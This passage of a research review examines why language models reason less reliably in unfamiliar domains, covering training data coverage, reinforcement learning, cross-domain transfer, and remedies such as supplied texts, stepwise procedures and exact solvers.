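Familiarity could still be part of the explanation. The prompts described cases as coded facts and a diagram, rather than in the form of the judgments and briefs that models have in their training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary legal prose might hide the weakness, because a model could adapt an argument it had already seen. If so, the same model might appear stable in a well-documented area of law and fail in an obscure one with similarly structured rules. Their test covers only US trade secret law and has no human scores for comparison.

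### Questions that combine several sciences

If models depend on having seen facts combined, they should find it even harder to connect facts from different domains. Designing a material, for instance, can require chemistry, solid-state physics and an estimate of cost. In *XDomainBench*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 8,598 conversations that each draw on one to four of 20 domains, most of them sciences. They counted a conversation as a success if the model answered a large enough share of its questions correctly.

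On questions with definite answers, six large models succeeded in an average of 38.7% of conversations with one domain, 28.1% with two, 26.7% with three and 27.1% with four, so nearly all the loss came with the second domain. On these questions, only recall, one of Gong and colleagues' two measures of single answers, showed the decline they describe, which speeds up as they add domains. Average recall fell from 28.8% to 25.8%, 22.5% and 18.2%.

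The scores may partly reflect the style of an answer. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, beat GPT-5.2 by 75% to 43% with one domain and by 49% to 27% with four, though GPT-5.2 is far more capable on almost any other test. An AI judge that graded meaning instead of wording found a similar decline for the models overall, from 37% to 27%, which makes the trend more believable than the ranking.

The trend has at least two explanations. Gong and colleagues compared the opening question of each combined conversation with questions from its separate domains and found an immediate drop, so errors carried from earlier turns can't be the whole cause. But they didn't check whether a model knew each fact a combined question required. Text that combines three sciences is also rarer than text about any one of them, and Gong and colleagues accept that familiarity may contribute.

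### Is structure a rival to coverage?

If structure were a fully separate cause, models should stay unreliable even when the prompt supplies every fact. They did in the trade secrets test, but not in an experiment by Greenblatt, who gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed. When the tables and questions were repeated, it correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, still without written reasoning. Models can evidently follow a chain when each link is a simple match in a table, but weighing many routes against one another still seems difficult for them.

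When a model has to recall facts, structure seems to matter as part of coverage, because training has to connect the facts as well as include them. Models could combine two facts through a shared country but mostly not through a shared year, although they knew the facts in both cases. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the same model succeeded or failed depending on which facts its training had connected. Karmim and colleagues likewise found that training on text that combined facts about some invented people didn't help with questions about others.

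Covering how facts interact is much harder than covering each fact alone. A hundred laws form 4,950 pairs. A corpus could contain thousands of discussions of every law but none of how most pairs interact, and a count of its documents would still make the domain look well covered. A shortage of text about interactions might also explain why the largest losses in DiagnosticIQ came on equipment whose rules link several systems, though nobody has counted the relevant text.

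None of these studies varied structure and coverage separately. Researchers could do so by inventing two domains with equal numbers of facts and meaningless names. Each fact would affect one other fact in the first domain and ten in the second. They would train copies of a small model on each domain, varying how often the text mentioned each fact and how many worked examples connected the facts. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) uses similar worlds, in which a model learns how a relates to b and b to c, sees some of the resulting links from a to c, and has to infer others.

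The test problems would also need to involve equal amounts of work, which the network task did not. For example, a test could compare one change that has twelve consequences with twelve unrelated changes. If structure is a separate cause, accuracy should stay lower in the densely connected domain however many worked examples the training includes. If the cause is too little text that connects the facts, the gap should close once the number of examples catches up with the number of connections.

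## Can further training make an unfamiliar domain stable?

Further training can take a model from almost always failing in an unfamiliar domain to regularly succeeding. But reinforcement learning usually works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, and whether it does depends partly on its earlier exposure to the domain. Gains in one domain also spread to others, though unevenly. The studies that measured these effects used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their percentages may not hold for the leading commercial models.

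### Why reinforcement learning needs occasional successes

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each problem several times, often 16. A program scores the attempts, and training makes those that score above average more likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

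1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% success rate, the chance that 16 tries give it at least one success to learn from is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%. With a success rate of 0.05%, the chance is 1 − 0.9995¹⁶ ≈ 0.8%.

Researchers call this chance pass@k. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k tries succeed. A model with a high pass@k and a low pass^k can find the right answer but doesn't do so reliably. Reinforcement learning suits such a model well because it can make the occasional success the usual result.

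Long tasks magnify differences between domains here too. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a model gets 95% of steps right in one domain and 85% in another. It completes about 7.7% of tasks in the first domain and 0.03% in the second. With 16 tries per task, it succeeds at least once on 72% of tasks in the first domain and on about 0.5% in the second. If only finished tasks earn a reward, the same amount of training in both domains will mostly improve the domain where the model was already better.

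A very low success rate doesn't make training hopeless, because training uses many problems. If a run gives the model 512 problems at a time, with one attempt at each and a 0.05% chance of success per attempt, it would still produce about one success every four batches.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested the argument on three small models, using two invented operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 52814 becomes 28145. The other adds three to the first digit, so 52814 becomes 82814. Qu trained the models on each operation separately until they made almost no mistakes, then gave them problems that required two to four operations in a row. No model solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries at each. The table shows how often the models succeeded on a single try before and after reinforcement learning.

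| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Two of the models learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen some examples that combined the operations. Gemma learned without such examples, but according to the training logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each before reinforcement learning began. That is roughly one success in 20,000 tries, too rare to show up on the 150 test problems. A model that scores zero on a benchmark may therefore still learn from reinforcement learning.

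Knowing the separate operations was not enough, just as models in the two-hop tests knew two facts but failed to connect them. Qu also trained models that had never practised the second operation alone. After 300 combined examples, they solved 0.1% to 0.5% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%. Yet before reinforcement learning, these models almost never got the second operation right on its own. Qu accepts that the results don't yet show that testing a model's separate skills predicts anything that its overall success rate doesn't.

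### How much earlier exposure is enough?

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

In one experiment, a model was pretrained on problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single try but not the chance of at least one success in 128 tries, so it made the model more consistent without extending the range of problems it could solve. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved occasionally, did extend that range. It raised the chance of a success in 128 tries by up to 42 points, and the model also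 improved on problems of 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in the training. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard for the model.

Another experiment varied exposure directly. It used problems with the same kinds of calculation in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second, and the share of pretraining devoted to those two-operation problems differed between models. Every model then had the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each setting.

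When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to it. A share of 1% was enough for the models to succeed there, even on problems of 20 operations. The problems and the later training were the same, so exposure must have caused the difference. This is some of the strongest evidence that coverage matters. It also suggests that simple examples can be enough, because the models had never seen a long problem in the second setting before reinforcement learning.

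The 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to large models. In this experiment, 1% was 100 million tokens, but in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a domain with a 0.01% share would have a billion. If the amount of text matters more than its share, many specialised domains could have enough. Zhang and colleagues kept the size of the corpus fixed, so their results don't show which matters more.

More pretraining can also make reinforcement learning work faster. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move. The better a model had become at predicting human games, the better it did at puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining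 also improved more for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared when a 1-billion-parameter language model was pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. If well-covered and poorly covered domains differ in the way that easy and hard puzzles do, the same amount of reinforcement learning would widen the gap between them. Shen and colleagues didn't compare domains, so this remains a prediction.

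Mid-training can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on their hardest problems, with the same total compute. Using most of the compute for mid-training gave the best single-try accuracy on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better on longer ones. A developer who mainly wants reliable results on tasks slightly beyond a model's current ability might therefore put more compute into mid-training.

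### How much of mid-training should go to each domain?

More mid-training on a domain doesn't always help it. *Everything in Moderation* reports 30 mid-training mixtures for Qwen3-8B, each with a different split among five kinds of problem: ciphers, invented arithmetic operations, formal logic, puzzles and counterfactual questions. Each model trained on about 1.5 billion tokens. In every domain, models did best on average when that domain's share was between 10% and 40%. The estimated best share was about 10% for ciphers, 15% for logic, 16% for operations, 26% for counterfactual questions and 35% for puzzles.

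The researchers do not call these shares causal doses, because raising one domain's share lowers the others. Accuracy on ciphers, for example, might fall because the training data contained too many ciphers or too little logic. The best shares for the five domains add up to about 102%, so no mixture could provide them all, and an analysis of the shares together found no clear best mixture.

Accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 84% to 46% after further training on a mixture that contained none. In a control experiment that replaced all five kinds of problem with general educational web pages, it fell even lower, to 29%. Much of the loss may therefore come from extra training on other material, and not only from leaving out counterfactual questions.

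Most of this damage was temporary. The table compares a model mid-trained on a very uneven mixture, which left out two domains, with one mid-trained on an even mixture. Both models then received the same worked examples from all five domains, followed by a short period of reinforcement learning.

| Domain and its share of the mixture | Original model | After mid-training | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
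|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, 0% | 60% | 33% | 94% | 93% |
| Operations, 20% | 60% | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| Counterfactual questions, 0% | 84% | 46% | 86% | 89% |
| Counterfactual questions, 20% | 84% | 81% | 82% | 84% |

The worked examples more than made up for the missing shares, and the two models scored almost the same overall, at 65.9% and 66.1%. Worked examples can also help a model that hardly ever succeeds, because they show it correct solutions that it would have to find itself in reinforcement learning. In a model with no mid-training, they raised accuracy on ciphers from 7% to 66%. But the training and test problems followed the same rules, so these results don't show how well the model would handle new rules.

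Large gaps between domains remained. The researchers gave all the models from the main set of mixtures extra worked examples, weighted towards each model's weak domains. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points but narrowed none of the 240 gaps between pairs of domains by as much as five points. They note that their weighting formula could have shifted a gap by about seven points at most. Some of the gaps probably also reflect differences in difficulty. After all the training, the models in the table solved 21% and 28% of the puzzles, far below their scores on operations.

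### Does training in one domain help in others?

Writing separate examples and tests for every specialised domain would be expensive, so it matters how far training in one domain carries over to others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each run trained a model on 3,000 problems from one of six domains.

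Performance on mathematics, code and science problems improved after training on other domains as well as on their own. Performance on logic, simulation and table problems improved mainly after training on their own domain. In the simulation problems, the model has to predict what a piece of code will output, or find an input that would produce a given output, without running the code.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. In their abstract, they state as fact that models had limited exposure to logic, simulation and tables during pretraining, but in their analysis they call this a hypothesis. They did not count documents, and Qwen's pretraining data is not public. Simulation is also an odd example of a rare domain, because its problems come from a collection of Python code. The code is probably familiar, and only tracing it by hand may be rare.

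Difficulty could explain much of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on easier tests, but much less on the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The tasks with the lowest starting scores barely improved. By the sampling argument, any task with few initial successes should improve little, whether it is rare in pretraining or just hard.

Training on the domain itself did help. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39% on zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. Three similar models, trained mostly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less. Some of that difference probably comes from answer format, because the test gives partial credit and even a randomly completed grid should score more than 1%.

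*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also tested six domains. It reports that the benefit to other domains varied sharply with the training domain, and proposes choosing training problems partly by how much they help outside their own domain.

#### Law, finance and medicine

Training on mathematics and code seems to carry over poorly to less structured fields. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 tests to compare 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains the training had covered and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

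Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domains they had trained on, while two improved there by 25 points or more. Thirteen models improved more, or worsened less, in their training domains than elsewhere. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

For a fairer comparison, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and code, but both it and the code copy got worse on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code share a structured way of reasoning, while law and medicine require more judgement and background knowledge.

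But the third copy, whose training was meant for that group, also got worse on it, although it improved at mathematics. Poor transfer therefore can't be the whole problem. Some of the models may also have failed to answer in the required form. A finance model's accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, fell from 6.4% to 4.8% after reinforcement learning. Many of those tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing should have scored much higher. The drop is therefore weak evidence about legal reasoning.

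The evidence from medicine is clearer. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen after the same medical training. One was an ordinary version, and the other had already been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics and code. After training on medical examples, the ordinary version averaged 52.8% on five medical tests and the reasoning version averaged 38.1%. Reinforcement learning on medical problems then raised the ordinary version's average to 60.0% but lowered the reasoning version's to 31.5%.

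Lack of medical knowledge probably explains part of the gap. After training on the medical examples, 63% of the ordinary model's reasoning steps agreed with medical textbooks, compared with 56% for the reasoning version. The study suggests that training on mathematics and code conflicted with the medical material. But DeepSeek built the reasoning version from Qwen2.5-Math, which already specialised in mathematics, so the two models may have differed in medical knowledge before any training on reasoning.

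#### The same training can have opposite effects

Whether training in one domain helps or harms performance in others also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Gemma had already been post-trained and Qwen had not, so the difference may not come from pretraining.

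Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning changes how often a model chooses each strategy it already has. For example, training might favour simplifying a problem with algebra over checking every possibility. This would help in domains where algebra works but hurt in those that need an exhaustive search.

To look for such changes, they took 240 questions and compared 16 answers that Qwen gave to each before training with 16 it gave after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the earlier 16, but those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 of its answers 44% of the time.

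Training on mathematics can still help with a task the model rarely solves. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, it raised Qwen's success on a single try from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* attributes this to a rare but useful strategy becoming more common. A developer therefore can't assume that training will help or harm performance in an untested domain, and has to test the specific model in that domain.

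### Are checkable answers the real cause?

A rival explanation is that models are stable in mathematics and code because answers there are easy to check, so developers have trained models most heavily in those domains. In the strongest form of this view, a domain's share of pretraining data hardly matters, and reasoning would become as stable in law as in Python if developers could score legal answers as easily.

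Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested part of this view by changing both the training prompts and how answers were scored. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each. One copy worked on mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another answered open-ended chat requests, which were scored by a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model was never given a correct answer.

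| Test | Original model | Mathematics with checked answers | Chat with preference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Chat training improved the model's performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers did. This suggests that success in those domains doesn't depend on practice with checkable answers. The original model probably had much of the skill already, and either kind of training brought it out.

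The result doesn't show where that skill came from. It could have come from pretraining or from a mid-training stage with extra mathematics. Zhang and colleagues mention such a stage as a likely reason why Qwen models respond well to reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues also note that the reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning. Their training runs were small.

Checkability did matter for conversation, where the copy trained on checked mathematics answers scored about half as high as the one trained on chat. Much professional work, like conversation, has no single right answer, so the lack of a good way to score answers could limit progress even if the model was trained on plenty of text about the subject.

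Researchers can make some of these domains checkable by using multiple-choice questions. For *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 56,000 such questions from research papers. Reinforcement learning on part of this set raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on three public tests from 24.5% to 31.8%. In a training run on another part of the set, accuracy rose steadily in chemistry, physics and engineering, but more slowly and erratically in law, history and philosophy.

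All these fields had the same checkable format, so the format alone didn't produce equally steady gains. But the questions came from the science journal *Nature Communications*, and few concerned law or philosophy. The uneven gains may reflect how much reinforcement learning each field received, which would fit the rival explanation. Liu and colleagues also think the rapid early gains came from learning the multiple-choice format.

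Programming languages offer a better comparison, because a computer can test a program in any of them. *Agnostics* (2025) notes that models are much less capable in Fortran and Julia than in Python, partly because there is less training data for those languages. It describes a testing system that allows reinforcement learning in almost any programming language. Programs in the puzzle languages of EsoLang-Bench can be tested just as easily, but models did very badly when they had to write them directly, so testability alone doesn't ensure good performance. Developers may have trained models far less on these languages than on Python, however, so heavy training could still be the main reason models do better in Python.

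The two-setting experiment by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against the strongest form of the rival view. Every model had the same reinforcement learning with the same automatic checks, yet the models with almost no earlier exposure to the second setting failed there. But later training clearly has a large effect of its own. Of the two OLMo 2 models with identical pretraining, the one that had also been through reinforcement learning did far better at mathematics.

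Python is common in early training data and usually emphasised in later training, so either could explain its near-perfect score in DELEGATE-52. To test which matters more, a developer could give a model equal amounts of reinforcement learning in Fortran and Python, on the same problems, and see how much of the performance gap between the two languages remained. If the gap nearly disappeared, the usual emphasis on Python in later training would be the more likely cause. If a large gap remained, the smaller amount of Fortran in the earlier training data would be a better explanation, provided Fortran itself was no harder to use than Python.

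## Do supplied facts, instructions or tools make up for unfamiliarity?

Supplied facts, instructions and tools can make up for much of a model's unfamiliarity with a domain, but each addresses a different kind of failure. Facts help when the model lacks information it needs, step-by-step instructions help when it skips parts of a procedure, and tools help when it loses track of a long computation. These remedies matter because most companies that use a commercial model can't retrain it.

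Each remedy is also a test of why the model failed. Suppose a model makes mistakes on customs forms for a country it knows little about. If adding the tariff table to the prompt fixes them, the model lacked facts. If the mistakes remain, the model may be combining the right rates incorrectly. The test works only if the table contains the information the form requires.

### Separating recall from reasoning

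Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate the two causes without supplying anything. They gave 15 open models the same multiple-choice questions twice. In the fast condition, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the slow condition, it reasoned in writing first. They took fast accuracy as a measure of recall and defined the reasoning gain as

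gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy = corrections − overthinking.

Qwen 7B scored 67.8% when it answered fast and 71.8% when it reasoned slowly. Reasoning changed wrong fast answers to right ones on 11.8% of the questions (corrections) and right fast answers to wrong ones on 7.7% (overthinking).

Across 13 subject areas, the average gain was largest in mathematics (19.0 points), physics (11.5) and chemistry (8.6). It was slightly negative in law (−0.9), history (−1.4) and political science (−3.0). Yang and colleagues explain that a model often gets a mathematics question wrong because it has to guess a result it could otherwise work out, whereas in history it more often doesn't know the necessary fact. Further writing can't supply the missing fact and can introduce false ones that lead the model away from a right answer.

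Missing knowledge alone wouldn't make the gain negative, though. If a model knew nothing about a question, both answers would be guesses and the gain would average zero. A subject can also show a loss because the model already knows it well. Let A be fast accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and s the share of right answers it spoils. Then

gain = c(1 − A) − sA.

With Qwen 7B, reasoning corrected 36.5% of wrong fast answers (c) and spoiled 11.4% of right ones (s). If those rates were the same in every subject, reasoning would raise accuracy by 12.6 points where fast accuracy was 50% and lower it by 4.2 points where fast accuracy was 85%. The rates do vary between subjects, but a drop in accuracy after reasoning is still weak evidence of missing knowledge unless fast accuracy is low.

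The losses may also be typical of models that had little training in reasoning. QwQ 32B, which had such training, gained in 12 of the 13 areas. It gained 10.5 points in law, where the ordinary Qwen 32B lost 2.3 points.

#### Is a fast answer really recall?

A model may reason even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a model to answer without reasoning. The first asked for only the final answer. The second supplied the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, reasoning improved the commercial model Qwen4-Max's score by 2.7 points over the first method and 16.0 points over the second. When asked for only the final answer, the model wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions, so its score under the first method already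 included much of the benefit of reasoning.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that four models were least able to answer without thinking on questions about science, technology and mathematics. If the same was true of the 15 earlier models, their fast scores in mathematics were too high, so the real gain there was even larger.

Reasoning can also help models recall facts that they miss when they answer immediately. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash short factual questions, most of which didn't require multiple steps. On one set, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Real reasoning helped more, partly because the model listed related facts before answering. When it invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong, which fits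 Yang and colleagues' explanation of overthinking.

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra reasoning did not consistently make 14 reasoning models more accurate on factual questions, and that it led GPT-5 mini to make up more facts. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compared reasoning with no reasoning rather than longer reasoning with shorter.

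No one seems to have repeated the 13-subject study directly on newer models. The closest study is *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with thinking switched on and off. The LSAT is a law school admission test whose questions supply all the facts. Over 1,037 questions, thinking raised Claude's score by 3.9 points in logical reasoning and 0.2 in reading comprehension. On a separate official test of 77 questions, neither model with thinking on missed a question that it had answered correctly with thinking off.

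GPT-4o mini, an older model, behaved more like the original 15. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026), extra reflection raised its physics score from 25.0% to 34.9% and lowered its law score from 34.5% to 28.0%. Only the physics change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of subjects.

### Supplying texts in law and medicine

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supplied facts directly. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions in law and medicine under three conditions: without a reference text, with one, and with one altered to point to a wrong answer. The 1,127 legal questions concern pairs of European Union laws in which one act repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. The medical questions come from MedQA, a set of exam questions about patients.

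| Model | Law: no text | Law: correct text | Law: altered text | Medicine: no text | Medicine: reference text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Mistral 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

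The texts raised Gemini's score by 27.0 points in law but only 2.8 in medicine, and gpt-oss-120b's by 29.9 points in law but only 2.3 in medicine. They eliminated 92% of Gemini's legal errors and only 21% of its medical ones, so the difference isn't explained by the models having less room to improve in medicine.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models have learned medicine, which rests on a fairly stable body of evidence, but haven't learned how laws change and override one another. The legal failures came mainly from missing facts, judging by the customs-form test.

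However, the two sets of texts were very different. A language model wrote the legal questions from the documents that the researchers later supplied, and it was told to make them impossible to answer without those documents. The medical questions already existed, and another model generated passages to go with them. A legal text therefore almost always contained the answer, while a medical passage might have repeated what the model knew or left out what it needed. On questions from an ordinary exam, without any texts, Gemini averaged 87.3% in law and 91.7% in medicine. That gap of about four points is much smaller than the 16-point gap between the two main sets. A fairer comparison would use existing questions in both fields and texts that experts had checked.

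#### Do models check what they are given?

Gemini scored 70.5% on the legal questions from memory but 14.0% with altered texts, although the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading material. It must have given up a correct answer on more than half of the questions. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so Gemini was following the false text. Molfetta and colleagues describe this as a general failing, in which supplied texts improve a model's accuracy but make it scrutinise the evidence less.

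The results support the first half of that claim better than the second. If someone changes the date on which a regulation takes effect, a careful lawyer who had only the altered text would also give the wrong answer. A test of whether models scrutinise a text would need to include some sign of the change, such as a second document that contradicts the altered one. The weakness isn't specific to law either, because four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. The practical risk for a company is that a model is likely to follow an outdated document as readily as a current one.

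### Delivering a procedure one step at a time

Some work depends less on facts than on following a procedure. Models vary greatly here too, with best scores ranging from 57% to 100% across SOP-Bench's domains. *One Step at a Time* describes two ways of delivering the same written procedures to four open models. In one, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one instruction at a time, sending the next only after the model reported that it had finished.

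An answer counted as correct only if the model had also used at least half of the tools that the procedure called for. This rule matters because, when models had the whole procedure for checking business customers, each reached 31% to 49% of its right answers without doing the required checks.

| Procedure | Ministral 3 8B, whole | Ministral 3 8B, by step | Kimi K2.5, whole | Kimi K2.5, by step | Average change, four models |
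|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting faked traffic | 6% | 64% | 52% | 72% | +39.8 |
| Registering patients | 59% | 70% | 98% | 91% | +13.3 |
| Classifying dangerous goods | 57% | 78% | 96% | 93% | +3.1 |
| Detecting referral abuse (version 2) | 60% | 38% | 96% | 85% | −14.0 |
| Classifying videos | 60% | 44% | 83% | 65% | −21.6 |

Separate steps raised the score of Ministral, the smallest model, from 61.0% to 67.5% across 12 domains. The other three models gained little or got slightly worse. The gains came mostly where models had been skipping steps. The average gain in patient registration came mainly from GLM 5, whose score rose from 48% to 100%.

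The losses came in procedures that branch, where the next step depends on earlier results. A model given only the current step can't tell which details will matter later, change the order of the steps, or work around a mistake in the instructions. In a pilot run on customer service, the order of the steps led models to label a case "escalated" before checking whether it was already resolved. Putting the "resolved" test first cut the disadvantage of separate steps from 14 points to 4.

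The wording of the instructions made a larger difference than how the model received them. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 61% of tasks with the original procedures and 83% with the researchers' rewritten versions, which named the tool for each step, gave exact thresholds and covered special cases. In early trials, adding words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" without these details had made almost no difference. This suggests that many of the original failures came from gaps in the instructions, which an experienced employee might have filled from knowledge of the job.

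### Handing the computation to a tool

Supplying facts or instructions will not help much if a model knows the rules but loses its place while applying them. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied this failure using puzzles in which a model has to put a list in a given order by swapping neighbouring items. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. In one condition, the model worked alone and wrote out each step. In another, it could pass the puzzle to a program that finds an exact solution. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

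| Depth of puzzle | Working alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 swaps | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

When the model used the solver, its remaining errors came from copying the puzzle in wrongly or misreporting the result. Because the solver worked out the whole solution, the table shows the most that a tool could contribute. Real domains rarely have a program that accepts the whole problem.

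Guo and colleagues define the deterministic horizon as the depth at which a model working alone succeeds half the time. In their account, the risk of an error rises with each step, unlike the constant risk behind p^N. For GPT-4o, the fitted chance of getting through d steps without an error is

e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²),

which falls to one half at about 22 steps and to 95% at between two and three. The risk per step is about 2% at the start and roughly doubles by step 22. They attribute the increase to the model's attention, the mechanism by which it refers back to earlier text, becoming more thinly spread. Their measurements of attention fit this explanation but don't prove it.

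Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy by 6.2 points on puzzles of up to ten swaps, but by only 0.2 points on puzzles of more than 40. The test used one small model and one set of examples, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from more training.

### Is the limit the same in every kind of task?

On the swapping puzzles, all 12 models had a horizon, the number of exact steps a model can track, of between 19 and 31 steps. Each model's horizon varied by only about two to five steps between types of task, which included arithmetic, Python code, database queries and website navigation. GPT-4o's, for example, ranged from 19 to 24. If this held generally, large differences between domains would have to come from something other than the horizon.

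Other evidence contradicts it even for exact tracking. In tests by Chapra and colleagues, the length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time was about 11 times as long with variables as in a network of alliances. Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a step, since a new alliance can change many relationships but a swap moves only two items. The database queries in the horizon study had an average of 7.8 join conditions (rules for matching rows between tables), so the steps in its horizons of 21 to 30 steps must be smaller than a join. Similar horizons in different tasks may therefore represent different amounts of work.

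The horizons also fit poorly with some of the study's other scores. Llama 3.3 70B has a horizon of 28 and GPT-4o has a horizon of 22, yet Llama solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6%, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o). The method may therefore be unable to measure a difference of only a few steps between two tasks.

None of the eight task types came from a rare domain, so the study doesn't test unfamiliarity. Its results are compatible with a roughly common limit on tracking steps and large differences in what models know about each field. Some large gaps remain even when a model doesn't have to keep its place. When a server released each step, Kimi K2.5 scored 99% at flagging content and 59% at checking business customers.

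### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What someone has to prepare | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | The model lacks a fact or rule | Accurate, current texts that contain the answer | The model follows errors in the text |
| Separate steps | The model skips or reorders work | A complete procedure, tested and divided into steps | The model can't look ahead |
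| Exact solver | The model loses track of a long computation | A program for the task and a format for passing problems to it | The model copies the problem wrongly |

Texts are the easiest of the three to try. A developer can take 50 tasks that a model failed, add the relevant passage to each prompt by hand, and count how many it now gets right. If the number is high, the next step is to build a system that finds the right passage each time and removes outdated ones, which takes more work. Molfetta and colleagues supplied the correct documents themselves, so a working system would probably gain less than their 27 to 30 points.

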